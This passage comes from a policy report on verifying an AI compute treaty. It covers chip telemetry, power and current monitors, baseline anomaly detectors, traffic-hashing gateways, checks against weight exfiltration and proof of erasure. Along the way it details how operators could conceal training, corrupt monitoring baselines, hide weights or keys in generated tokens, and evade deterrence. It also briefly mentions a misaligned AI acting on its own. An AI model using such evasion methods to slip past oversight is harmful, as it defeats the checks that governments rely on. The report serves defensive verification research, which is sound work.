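chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (theoretical operations per hour × utilisation).

The count includes each necessary operation once and excludes repeated calculations. A run at the cap takes 694,000 chip-hours at 40 per cent utilisation. If the verifier assumes that a good operator could reach 50 per cent, it credits the run with only 556,000 chip-hours, and an honest operator who reached 40 per cent has to explain the other 139,000. If the verifier assumes 40 per cent and the operator secretly reaches 50, the operator has 139,000 chip-hours to spare, enough for a quarter of another run at the cap. Baker and colleagues would set the assumed utilisation high and help honest operators to reach it, with compensation if necessary.

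At a large site, a small error in this figure can hide a violation. If the operator of the 100,000 chips secretly raises utilisation from 40 to 41 per cent, it gains 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP in a quarter, enough for seven runs at the cap. To rule out even one such run, the verifier would have to know the achievable utilisation to within about an eighth of a percentage point. Baker and colleagues expect significant error bars on such estimates, so they would compare declared jobs with physical measurements, such as a chip's power use over time.

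Inspectors can avoid accounting for some chips' work by showing that those chips could not have completed a forbidden run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes dividing a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with connections between pods too slow for joint training. Each pod's efficiency then matters much less. A pod working alone would need 226 days to reach the cap, so it could not complete a forbidden run within a quarter. But this argument requires evidence that the pods stayed separate throughout the quarter, which counting cables on inspection day cannot provide.

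## Monitoring what chips do when no inspector is present

To know what happened in a data centre between visits, inspectors need instruments that serve the same purpose as seals and cameras by recording the chips' activity in a way the operator cannot alter. Baker and colleagues describe three kinds: security features inside the chips, sensors outside the chips that measure physical quantities such as power, and taps on the network cables. Which kinds a verifier can use depends largely on whose equipment it is willing to trust.

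### Security features inside the chip

Nvidia's chips already measure their own power draw, temperature, clock speed, memory use and data traffic, and software can read these values without slowing the chip. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine such readings, taken once a second, to tell training from other work. They collected about 117 chip-hours of data on nine types of chip, singly and in groups of up to eight, and trained a classifier that takes a vote among 400 decision trees. It was right 98.2 per cent of the time and misclassified about 3 per cent of other work as training. On the hardest kinds of disguised work, which it had not been trained on, its accuracy was between 43 and 87 per cent.

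The readings contain no weights, code or training data, so an operator gives away little by sharing them. But they reach the verifier through software that the operator controls, so the operator could invent them or replay those of a permitted job. Gargiulo and Kulp describe this weakness in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume that the chip will stop anyone from switching the readings off or substituting false ones, which no chip can guarantee yet.

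A chip could also sign a certificate stating which code and data it used to produce a model. This requires secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software, and a signing key that nobody can extract. Such certificates already exist in a limited form. Baker and colleagues think this approach could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, because the verifier would not have to infer from outside what the chip was doing. But the verifier must trust everyone who designed and made the chip. The United States would have to trust Chinese chips in some Chinese data centres, and China would have to trust American chips in American ones.

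Such features have a poor security record. According to Baker and colleagues, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

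A built-in meter that counts FLOP would be the most direct way to verify a treaty that caps them. H100s already have counters for this, but Ansari notes that Nvidia designed them for finding faults and that software can access them. One proposal would spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each counting down an allowance of permitted computation. Together, the blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of the chip's area. Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters, and another four years to get them into enough data centres.

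Ansari also argues that such hardware need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is the standard in IAEA safeguards. This standard is sensible but harder to meet with electronics than with brass seals, because someone who gains control of an electronic counter may be able to restore the expected number.

### Measuring power from outside

A verifier who doesn't trust the chips can put its own meter on the cable that supplies them. Every operation uses energy, so it might seem that a power meter could measure the total amount of computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show why it does so only poorly. In their model,

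power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead,

where the overhead includes cooling and the power an idle chip draws. The meter shows only the total. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. A little work at a high energy cost can therefore draw the same power as a lot of work at a low one.

The three researchers derived the largest amount of hidden work that a normal-looking reading allows:

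hidden operations = (spread in energy per declared operation × declared operations + spread in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation.

In measurements on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, an operation in the declared format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, while a hidden one could use as little as 0.51. If declared work occupies 42 per cent of the chip's capacity, that 1.09-picojoule range leaves room for hidden work equal to 0.42 × 1.09 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.90 of capacity. The overhead, which can vary by 41 watts, adds another 0.26. The total of 1.16 can exceed the chip's full capacity because the hidden work can use a number format that runs twice as fast.

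This worst case combines several extremes that may never occur together, and the lowest energy figure comes from calculations that produce nothing useful. But in a real test, the team hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity without changing the total energy. The true limit for this kind of meter is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

Re-running the declared work to measure its energy use would lower the upper figure to 0.34. Further assumptions about the hidden work and the overhead bring it down to 0.059. Both reductions depend on knowing the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method can yet establish independently. Without it, re-running the work barely lowers the figure. For the 100,000 chips in the earlier example, even 5.9 per cent of a quarter's capacity is 18 times the treaty's cap. This is only a rough indication, because Kimpson and colleagues have not extended their bound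 from one chip to a whole site.

### Recognising training by its rhythm

A power meter is more useful for finding out what kind of work is running. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls in the same rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adapts a method from sonar that can follow such a rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. The method needs only a meter that takes two readings a second.

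They tested the tracker on simulated data. In five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96 per cent of unconcealed training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The best of eight concealment methods hid training in up to 73 per cent of these recordings, but over a whole day the tracker still caught at least 87 per cent of the runs. In small experiments, training concealed this way also needed about two to four times as much computation to reach the same result. If that held at full scale, a 29-day run on a thousand chips would take at least eight weeks, giving the tracker more time to detect it.

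Other work with a regular rhythm can also trigger the tracker. A bigger limitation is that the simulated run accounted for 90 per cent of the site's AI workload, and smaller training runs were part of the normal background. The results therefore do not show that the tracker would detect the operator in the earlier example, who needs only 322 of 100,000 chips.

Sensors close to the chips avoid this dilution. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cable of a single H200, a successor to the H100, and measured the current ten million times a second. They recorded 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work in 930 five-second samples. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not seen. They then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by between 28 and 69 per cent. For each disguise, they tested a detector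 trained on the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of the disguised training in three cases and between 48 and 88 per cent in the fourth. An additional rule raised detection in the fourth case to at least 98 per cent.

Such a probe would give a verifier better evidence than the chip's own readings, because the operator would have to change the work itself to change the current. But the probe might also reveal more than those readings do. Gargiulo and Kulp list earlier experiments that used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and weights, and even users' text. The operator must therefore trust that the probe won't pass on its raw measurements. Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use the same simple, openly documented devices, keep them off the internet, and take apart a random sample of them. Suitable probes are already on sale, but nobody sells a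 tamper-proof monitoring system built around them.

### Checking against a baseline of permitted work

A classifier has to recognise training even when it is disguised in ways that were missing from the classifier's examples. In their 2024 report on verification mechanisms, Scher and Thiergart suggested an alternative in which inspectors record the permitted work on the operator's own chips and treat any later departure from that baseline as suspicious. Of the methods that researchers have tested on AI chips, this is the closest to continuity of knowledge, though it preserves knowledge of a pattern of activity rather than the state of an object.

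*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports what appears to be the first test of this idea with an external sensor. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of data from one H200, using a current probe on its supply cable. The permitted activities were reading users' prompts, generating answers and standing idle. Kimpson divided the recordings into five-second windows and described each by 25 features, such as how the current fluctuated at different frequencies.

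The detector was trained only on permitted work. It repeatedly splits the data at random and gives a window a high score if a few splits separate it from the rest. Kimpson set the threshold so that 95 per cent of windows from separate recordings of permitted work scored below it. Since a single window can exceed the threshold by chance, the monitor raised an alarm only if three out of five consecutive windows exceeded it.

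The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had concealed in five ways. On a separate test day, the permitted work contained 192 episodes of hidden training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The recording cut four short, and the monitor detected the other 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. In 8.8 hours of permitted work without hidden training, it raised one false alarm.

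These results are better than those of the two classifiers, but the comparison is not quite fair. Kimpson did not test the kind of concealment that most reduced detection in both earlier studies, and the hidden training did not adapt to the detector. Of the 188 episodes, 47 began while an alarm was already active. The 99.9 per cent figure comes from data that Kimpson used during development, although the test-day results do not. The model had only 168 million weights and ran on one chip, whereas a forbidden training run would use hundreds or thousands of chips.

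One alarm in 8.8 hours would also be far too many at a large site. With a probe on each of 100,000 chips, the same rate would produce about 11,000 alarms an hour. The rate for busy chips is even less certain, because the chip was busy for only 28 minutes of the 8.8 hours. The monitor raised no alarm in those 28 minutes, but that is consistent with a rate as high as six an hour.

An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. The alarm was on almost constantly when the chip ran undeclared scientific-style calculations, which the treaty might well permit. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, such as a broken seal.

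### When the baseline is wrong

Kimpson's most important result for a treaty concerns mistakes in the baseline. If inspectors record the chip while it generates answers but forget to record it standing idle, the monitor raises an alarm when the chip is idle. In the experiment, it was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the idle time. Such a monitor is useless, but the fault is obvious, and inspectors can make a better recording.

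Inspectors may get no such warning if the baseline is corrupted. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record what they believe is permitted work, the detector may learn to accept training as normal. In one test, training made up 7 per cent of the data the detector learned from, and the detector then flagged none of the windows from another run of ordinary training. The operator can also corrupt the recordings that set the threshold. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of these recordings, which pushed the threshold above the scores of the hardest concealed run. The detector then missed that run completely. It also raised fewer false alarms, so inspectors might have thought it was working better.

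An honest mistake can have the same effect. In one case, the detector had learned only from answer generation, but Kimpson set the threshold using idle time as well. The idle windows were unfamiliar to the detector and scored so high that they raised the threshold above the scores of almost all training. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on permitted work. Leaving a kind of work out of the baseline is therefore sure to be visible only if it is missing from both the data the detector learns from and the data used to set the threshold.

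Inspectors can check for silent failures by running a job they know is training. A working detector flagged every window of this test. The detector with the misplaced idle recordings flagged only 0.17 per cent, so a single test would have exposed the fault. But when Kimpson corrupted the threshold with 90 seconds of training, the detector still flagged more than 99 per cent of ordinary training while missing the concealed run. The test job must therefore resemble permitted work as closely as a hidden job would, and inspectors cannot be sure they have thought of the best way to disguise training.

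If the baseline is corrupt, a year without alarms is not evidence of compliance, just as a seal on a drum is little evidence of its contents if nobody measured them before sealing it. Kimpson points to a similar difficulty in verifying nuclear warheads, where inspectors may compare each warhead with a reference item but must first establish that the reference item is genuine.

Kimpson concludes that inspectors must witness the baseline recording while the operator cannot train, but does not explain how they could ensure this on the operator's own chips. Baker and colleagues would record the permitted work on the verifier's chips instead. This would prevent the operator from corrupting the baseline, but the baseline would then have to match work running on different hardware. Even on the same chip, comparison with a short baseline from one day flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on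 other days. Inspectors would have to return for several recording sessions, and again whenever the operator introduced a new kind of job.

### Fingerprinting the traffic

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Stock exchanges, telephone companies and security teams already use taps, but an AI operator would not let a rival government copy its customers' conversations or its model's weights. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway that would give the verifier only hashes of the traffic. The hashes serve as cryptographic commitments, like those for training transcripts.

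All cables between the data centre and the outside world would pass through such gateways. A gateway first rewrites each data packet's timing and other technical details, because a sender could hide a message in them. If this requires random numbers, the operator and the verifier generate them together so that neither can choose them. The gateway then hashes the packet's contents and sends the hash to the verifier through an optical fibre. A splitter, made by fusing strands of glass, sends the operator an identical copy of the signal. The operator calculates the hash independently and compares it with the copy to check that nothing else has left the building.

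The operator keeps the original data. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data for re-running in a closed facility like the one Shavit proposed. An operator who has deleted the data fails the check. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one, however much traffic there is.

In this design, neither side has to trust a processor made by the other, and both need to inspect only glass and similarly simple parts. This is a considerable advantage because nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that two rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. The gateway does not exist yet, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration model would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers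 for a few months.

A gateway at the edge of the site is meant to catch the results of a hidden training run when someone tries to send them out, but it cannot stop the run itself. Taps placed further inside could reveal more. If engineers divided a data centre into pods, as in the proposal discussed earlier, taps on every link between pods could provide continuous evidence that the pods remain separate, which a count of cables cannot. However, the links that chips use during training carry far more data, and nobody has shown that verifiers could tap them affordably at this scale.

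### Cheaters who want to stay hidden

The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) combines these taps with an audit room inside the data centre. The room would hold at least three small computing clusters with no outside connections, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster would repeat the selected work, and a result would leave the room only if all the clusters agreed. Nuclear researchers built similar systems to examine warheads. A computer analysed secret radiation measurements and showed inspectors only a pass or a fail.

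Cankaya hopes that zero-knowledge proofs could one day replace the room. These let an operator prove that a calculation produced a certain result without revealing its secret inputs. They are slow to produce. Proving a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights takes about 13 minutes on an A100, but inspectors need only a sample. Cankaya estimates that 100 chips could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day for a fleet of 200,000 chips. If none failed, inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.03 per cent of that day's inference broke the rules.

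The draft assumes that a state will cheat only if it expects to remain undetected. Cankaya takes this idea from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who call such a party a covert adversary. It will not cheat if

probability of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain.

A covert cheater has to escape notice every time. If each week of cheating has a 10 per cent chance of exposure, the chance of going undetected for a year is 0.9^52, or about 0.4 per cent. Several imperfect instruments may therefore be enough to deter a long programme of violations.

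They offer less protection against a single training run. At the same 10 per cent chance of detection a week, a four-week run would escape detection about two times in three, so to deter the state, the harm from exposure would have to be roughly three times what it hoped to gain. A government that expected a decisive advantage from the finished model might accept that risk, or might no longer care about exposure once it had the model. One reader of the draft raised a related objection, that the prospect of getting caught might not deter a misaligned AI system acting on its own.

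Deterrence also weakens if inspectors can't tell cheating from faults. A check might fail because of deception, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. If the verifier routinely accepts technical excuses, a cheater can use them too, but if it treats every fault as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical false alarms and agree beforehand on how to investigate them. Another reader replied that a patient cheater could stay within the normal rate of false alarms until inspectors learned to ignore them, an objection the draft does not yet answer well.

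The design depends most on physical guarding. Someone must continuously monitor who enters the data centre, which equipment they touch, how the taps are connected, and whether the servers emit suspicious radio signals or sounds. Inspectors would also examine random samples of the splitters and other simple parts. Cankaya would add seals as a safeguard but doubts that seals alone can soon protect equipment against an adversary whose abilities are unknown. Unlike a sealed plutonium store, the data centre would need cameras, sensors and perhaps resident guards all the time.

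At the servers, the guards would mainly have to stop the operator from moving large amounts of data past the taps. In the audit room, where the verifier's own computers would handle the operator's weights and customer data, the guards would have to prevent even very small leaks, because Cankaya warns that a few bits could matter.

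## Model weights: custody of something that can be copied

Material accounting works for plutonium because a state that moves 8 kg to a secret workshop has 8 kg less in its declared store. Copying a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged, so inspectors cannot tell from a complete inventory at the declared site whether other copies exist, or how many.

Suppose a data centre starts the year with one file of weights, receives none, ships none and ends the year with one. The material unaccounted for (MUF) is 1 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 0. If an employee copies the file to a disk in March and takes the disk home, MUF is still zero. Better instruments would not help, because copying the file leaves the original in place. In the odds formula used for seals and cameras, the inventory's chance of detecting the copy, d, is zero, so a clean inventory does not change the odds that a secret copy exists.

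### Three claims about one model

A verifier might want to know that nobody has changed the weights file, that this model is the one the chips are running, or that no other copy exists. Each claim needs different evidence. This three-way division is an inference from several proposals, each of which deals with part of the problem.

A hash is enough to show that the file is unchanged, even if nobody has been watching it. The developer hands over the hash at the baseline, and a trusted computer later recalculates it from the file and compares the two.

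A verifier can check which model the chips are running by repeating a sample of users' requests with the declared weights. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, cite a test of this kind that needs only 300 words or word fragments to detect, almost without error, that an operator has substituted a more coarsely rounded version of the model. They warn that some simpler tests, which compare only the model's intermediate calculations, prove less, because an operator could write any text it liked and compute matching values afterwards. Safety testing raises the same question, because the model that inspectors test must be the one the developer deploys.

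Examining a file cannot show that it is the only copy. The evidence has to come from unbroken containment since the weights were created. No such evidence exists for models older than the treaty, so inspectors have no initial knowledge to maintain. For a new model, containment would have to begin during training, because each checkpoint is a copy. It would also have to cover backups and developers' machines. Rinberg and colleagues mention a developer who uses valid credentials to send checkpoints to outside storage, and a training job that leaves its intermediate weights where other users can read them.

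A cap on training can work without this third claim, but rules on how people use a model depend on it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that inspectors can monitor every copy of a model only if they know about all inference. It proposes using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and monitoring that data centre closely.

### How quickly a terabyte can leave

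A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a file of 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 × 10^12 bits. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second it leaves in

8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^10 = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. If the site can send out only 1 megabyte per second, the same file takes a million seconds, about 12 days. A limit on outgoing data therefore gives guards time to notice a theft. According to Rinberg and colleagues, the AI developer Anthropic already uses such limits.

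The limit must still leave room for legitimate traffic. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that a company serving customers sends hundreds of gigabytes a day, while a limit of 1 megabyte per second allows only 86 gigabytes. A site that only trains models could accept a much lower limit. The limit applies only to data sent by cable, so guards would also have to search people and equipment at the door, since a one-terabyte disk fits in a pocket.

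Companies design these defences against outsiders and disloyal staff. Under a treaty, the operator itself may want an extra copy, and it employs the guards and holds the passwords. The verifier would therefore need its own people or instruments at every exit, including the gateways that record network traffic.

### Checking that outgoing text is genuine

An operator could also hide the weights in ordinary answers to customers, a method known as steganography. If "big" stands for 0 and "large" for 1, a sentence that uses either word can carry one secret bit. Rinberg and colleagues designed a check against this method.

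A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible token and draws one at random, using numbers generated from a seed. Anyone with the model, the user's request and the seed can repeat the draw. In the proposed system, a tamper-evident log records every request, answer and seed, and an isolated server reruns a random sample of the requests. A token that differs from the repeated draw may contain a hidden message, but it may also result from the rounding differences that complicate checking training runs. The server therefore estimates how likely rounding is to have caused each mismatch. If rounding is an unlikely cause, the server flags the token as suspicious, or as dangerous if the model also ranked it far below other possible tokens.

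An operator who wants to pass the check can choose only among tokens that the server would accept, so

hidden bits per token ≤ log₂(number of acceptable tokens).

A token can leak nothing if it is the only one the check would accept, and at most one bit if the check would accept two. In the experiments, only about 2 per cent of tokens left any real choice. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a Chinese model with 30 billion weights, the check reduced the possible leak to less than 0.5 per cent of what unchecked text could carry, while wrongly flagging 0.01 per cent of honest tokens. With that reduction, stealing a 1 TB model from a site that sends out 1 TB a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

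Cankaya and colleagues derive a less comforting estimate from the same result. They convert the 0.5 per cent into about 0.1 bits per token and apply it to a site where 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens a second. Such a site could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to move the 1 TB model in less than three days. The two estimates are consistent because, without checks, the larger site's text could carry more than 70 TB a day. A treaty should therefore limit the leak in megabytes per day, because even 0.5 per cent of a large site's output is a lot of data.

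The rate of false alarms also grows with the amount of text. A few hundred honest answers may contain 70,000 tokens, and at a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent, about seven of those tokens would look dangerous. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested a version of the check that raises the alarm at the first dangerous token. This version raised false alarms on nearly every honest stream of 250 answers, yet never detected the simpler of their two attacks.

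Their own method accumulates evidence from one answer to the next. The evidence starts at 1, and each answer multiplies it by

1 + λ × (A − q).

A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch that rounding would rarely cause, and 0 otherwise. The value q is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest answers contain such a mismatch, and λ is a stake that the monitor sets before seeing the answer. When answers are honest, the evidence does not grow on average, so its chance of ever reaching the alarm level of 200 is at most 1 in 200. With another 1 in 200 allowed for the risk that q is too low, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1 per cent, however long the monitoring lasts.

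When the attacker did not know the seed, the monitor caught all 1,000 simulated attacks on each of four models, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knows the seed can hide bits only where two tokens are almost tied and rounding could plausibly explain the choice. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught such attacks at 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose honest answers contain more large mismatches, the monitor caught none within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token.

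The harder case is the relevant one for a treaty, because an operator under inspection runs the servers and would normally know the seed. The test covered only 250 answers, which a site with 200,000 chips produces in a fraction of a second, so longer monitoring might do better. But longer monitoring can succeed only if the attack produces more of these mismatches than rounding does in honest operation.

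### Leaks too small to matter, except for keys

Exactly repeatable software, like DeepSeek's, would remove most of this cover. An operator could still stop an answer at a chosen point and blame faulty hardware. Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 hardware failures a day at a site with 200,000 chips, and each could convey up to 13 bits through where the answer stops, or about 1,250 bits a day in total. At this rate the 1 TB model would take about 18 million years to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would take five hours.

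Baker and colleagues propose containing the weights by encrypting them so that only monitored chips can decrypt them. An encrypted copy would be useless elsewhere, and inspectors would have to protect a short key instead of a terabyte of weights. But a leak far too slow to extract the weights would be fast enough to extract the key. At the undetected rate of 0.030 bits per token, a 256-bit key would fit into about 8,400 tokens, or roughly 30 answers of average length. Chips that never reveal the key to the operator's software would prevent this, but their security features would have to be better than those researchers have broken so far.

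### Proof of erasure

Inspectors may also want to confirm that a machine no longer contains any weights. *Memory Wipes*, samdorey's account of experiments by the company Amodo Design, reports that inspectors can do this without trusting the machine by filling its memory with other data.

The verifier sends a short random number. The machine uses it to calculate a long series of values, each dependent on earlier ones, until they fill the memory. The verifier then asks for the values at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply, which is long enough to read a stored value but too short to recalculate a missing one. In the tests, a processor could compute about 40,900 hashes in a millisecond, while recalculating a missing value would take at least 65,536. If the replies are correct and on time, the calculated values occupy the memory and leave no room for weights.

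From these tests, Amodo estimates that wiping the working memory of one tray of a GB200, a recent Nvidia server, would take 43 minutes. Wiping the disks too could take more than 24 hours, because a disk advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second averaged only about 160. The operator must also wipe everything at the same time, or it could move the weights from one disk to another. The operator could also borrow another server's memory. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* notes that nobody seems to have shown that reply times across a network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

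The machine needs some software to carry out the procedure, so a little memory has to stay unwiped. Amodo expects this to be less than a gigabyte, which is negligible for one tray. But if it were close to a gigabyte, a thousand four-chip trays could together hold most of the 1 TB model.

Regular wiping could also interrupt a hidden training run, which has to keep its weights stored from one day to the next. If inspectors wiped a site every week and nothing could leave between wipes, an operator would have to complete a run at the treaty's cap within a week, which would take more than 4,000 chips instead of the thousand that could finish in 29 days. Wiping the working memory would take up 0.4 per cent of the chips' time, and wiping the disks as well would take up about 14 per cent. This use of erasure is inferred from the experiments, and nobody has tried it at a data centre.

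Verifying erasure shows only that the inspected machine no longer holds the weights. If a treaty ordered a developer to delete a dangerous model, inspectors could confirm that no copy remained on the declared machines, but they could not check a disk that someone had removed the day before.

### Published weights and distillation

If a developer has published a model's weights, the claim that no other copy exists is false, but the other two claims become easier to verify. Inspectors can download the file, calculate its hash themselves and repeat users' requests on their own chips without having to protect the developer's secrets, though they would still have to protect users' privacy.

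Distillation passes on a model's abilities without moving the file. A developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains another model on the answers. Rinberg and colleagues assume an average answer of 2 kilobytes, so ten million answers come to 20 gigabytes, a fiftieth of the 1 TB file. The original file's hash stays the same, and every outgoing answer passes the check for hidden messages because it is a genuine output. Rinberg and colleagues say that distillation needs entirely different defences, such as limits on each customer's queries, identity checks and less access to the model's probabilities.

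In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024, according to Stan's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026) reports that the companies allegedly used millions of exchanges. China dismissed the accusation before planned talks, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

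Custody of the weights could not settle such a dispute, because both sides could agree that the files never left American servers. The relevant evidence would be records of who asked what and the training data of the Chinese models. A developer could commit to that data in a training transcript, but a verifier would still have to determine where the answers in it came from.

### What control of chips can still achieve

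The main reply to this is that weights can't be run without chips. Baker and colleagues favour accounting for computation partly because stored data and algorithms take up little space. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that computing resources are measurable and that only a few companies have enough of them. On this view, a treaty can tolerate secret copies as long as inspectors know where the chips are and what they are being used for.

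The reply is convincing for activities that need many chips. A state with a stolen model could not secretly serve hundreds of millions of users, and distillation requires a training run, which would count towards the cap. The reply is much less convincing for small-scale use. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold the 1 TB model. The draft treaty allows 16 outside declared sites, although its separate limit on memory might rule this out. If the operator stored each weight in half a byte, with some loss of quality, seven would be enough.

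Sixteen chips at the speed assumed earlier perform 6.4 × 10^15 useful FLOP per second. Producing one token takes about two operations per weight, so a model that uses all of its trillion weights for each token could produce at most 3,200 tokens a second. Rinberg and colleagues note that chips typically work three to five times less efficiently when generating text, which lowers the limit to roughly 600 to 1,100 tokens a second. That is enough for dozens of conversations at once, or dozens of copies of the model working on a cyberattack. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful model may not need large-scale deployment to be dangerous.

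The same sixteen chips could also train the stolen model further. They would take about six months to reach 10^23 FLOP, the most that the draft allows anyone to add to an existing model.

Progress in hardware and algorithms weakens the reply further. Suppose the draft's research bans failed and the computation needed for a given ability kept falling by two-thirds each year. A training run that needs 1,000 chips today would need 37 in three years. In four years it would need 12, which is fewer than the draft allows outside declared sites. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can indefinitely prevent any particular capability from spreading. They would use it to oversee the most advanced models while governments prepare defences. Controlling chips then delays the spread of a capability, and the length of the delay depends on how fast the hardware requirement falls.

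### Weapon designs and nuclear material

In the nuclear analogy, chips usually take the place of fissile material. Weights are more like a bomb design, which a spy can copy without anyone finding it missing. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history. In one of them, Toby Ord describes how Soviet spies defeated the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, and argues that the key ideas in AI would leak even if developers had security as tight as at Los Alamos. Nuclear safeguards concentrate on uranium and plutonium, which a state still needs once it has a bomb design, so they do not depend on keeping the design secret.

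Weights are easier to contain than ideas, since no scientist can memorize a trillion numbers. But stolen weights are more useful than a stolen bomb design, because a state with the design must still produce the plutonium, while one with the weights can skip most of the computation that went into them. A state with sixteen H100s would need about a century to repeat a training run of GPT-4's size, but could download a finished 1 TB model in 13 minutes.

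## Detection time: how much compute matters and how quickly it must be noticed

A verifier has to notice a violation in time to respond, so how often inspectors check should depend on how long a violation takes. The IAEA estimates how quickly a state could turn diverted material into weapon parts and plans its inspections accordingly. For a forbidden training run, the corresponding time depends on how many chips the violator has and on training methods, which keep improving.

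### From conversion time to inspection dates

Conversion time is the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal components of a bomb. The IAEA's estimates assume that the state has already built every plant it needs, practised on dummy components made from a substitute material, and tested the non-nuclear parts. The estimates exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the bomb.

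The IAEA's 2001 glossary defines detection time as the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery. Under the glossary's guideline, detection time should roughly match the conversion time. The agency used this guideline to derive three goals for detecting an abrupt diversion.

| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
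| Pure compounds, such as plutonium oxide, and unirradiated mixtures | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

Inspectors therefore need to check a store of plutonium oxide about once a month, but they can leave low-enriched uranium until the yearly stocktaking. For metal, the detection goal is longer than the conversion time. A state that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could have the components ready about three weeks before the inspectors came back.

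The IAEA's goal for each plant has two components. The quantity component concerns whether a significant quantity, such as 8 kg of plutonium, has gone missing over the balance period. The timeliness component, in the IAEA's 2022 edition, covers the periodic checks the agency needs to conclude that there was no abrupt diversion of that size during the calendar year. A stocktaking in December can reveal that plutonium disappeared in February, but by then the state has had ten months to use it.

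A check made on time can still miss a diversion. The agency's criteria set the probability of detection at 20, 50 or 90 per cent, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection.

### Uniform goals and state-specific targets

From the late 1980s, the IAEA applied the same criteria to every plant of a given type, whatever country it was in. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the timeliness goals were based on the assumption that any state might be able to process diverted material. A country with one research reactor therefore faced the same schedule for its fuel as a country with a large nuclear industry.

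In the early 2000s the agency began to write a separate approach for each state, and by 2014 it was using 53 of them. Analysts work out every technically plausible path to enough metal for a bomb. For example, a state might divert spent fuel, secretly reprocess it in a declared laboratory and convert the product to metal at a hidden site. The agency then sets a target for each step, such as a required probability of detecting it within a given period. The 2022 glossary accordingly redefined detection time as the time available to detect a step on such a path. Analysts consider a state's technical abilities, the quality of its accounts and its cooperation with inspectors, but they do not guess at its intentions.

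The IAEA argues that this lets inspectors concentrate on what matters instead of "mechanistically carrying out safeguards activities". Critics say it has also become harder to tell whether the agency meets its own goals. *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017), from the Washington think tank FDD, compares three of the agency's annual reports. The report for 2000 disclosed that inspectors had fully met the timeliness goals at 85 per cent of facilities with weapons-usable material and partly met them at another 7 per cent. The report for 2010 gave only one figure for objectives met in each group of plants, and the report for 2015 gave none.

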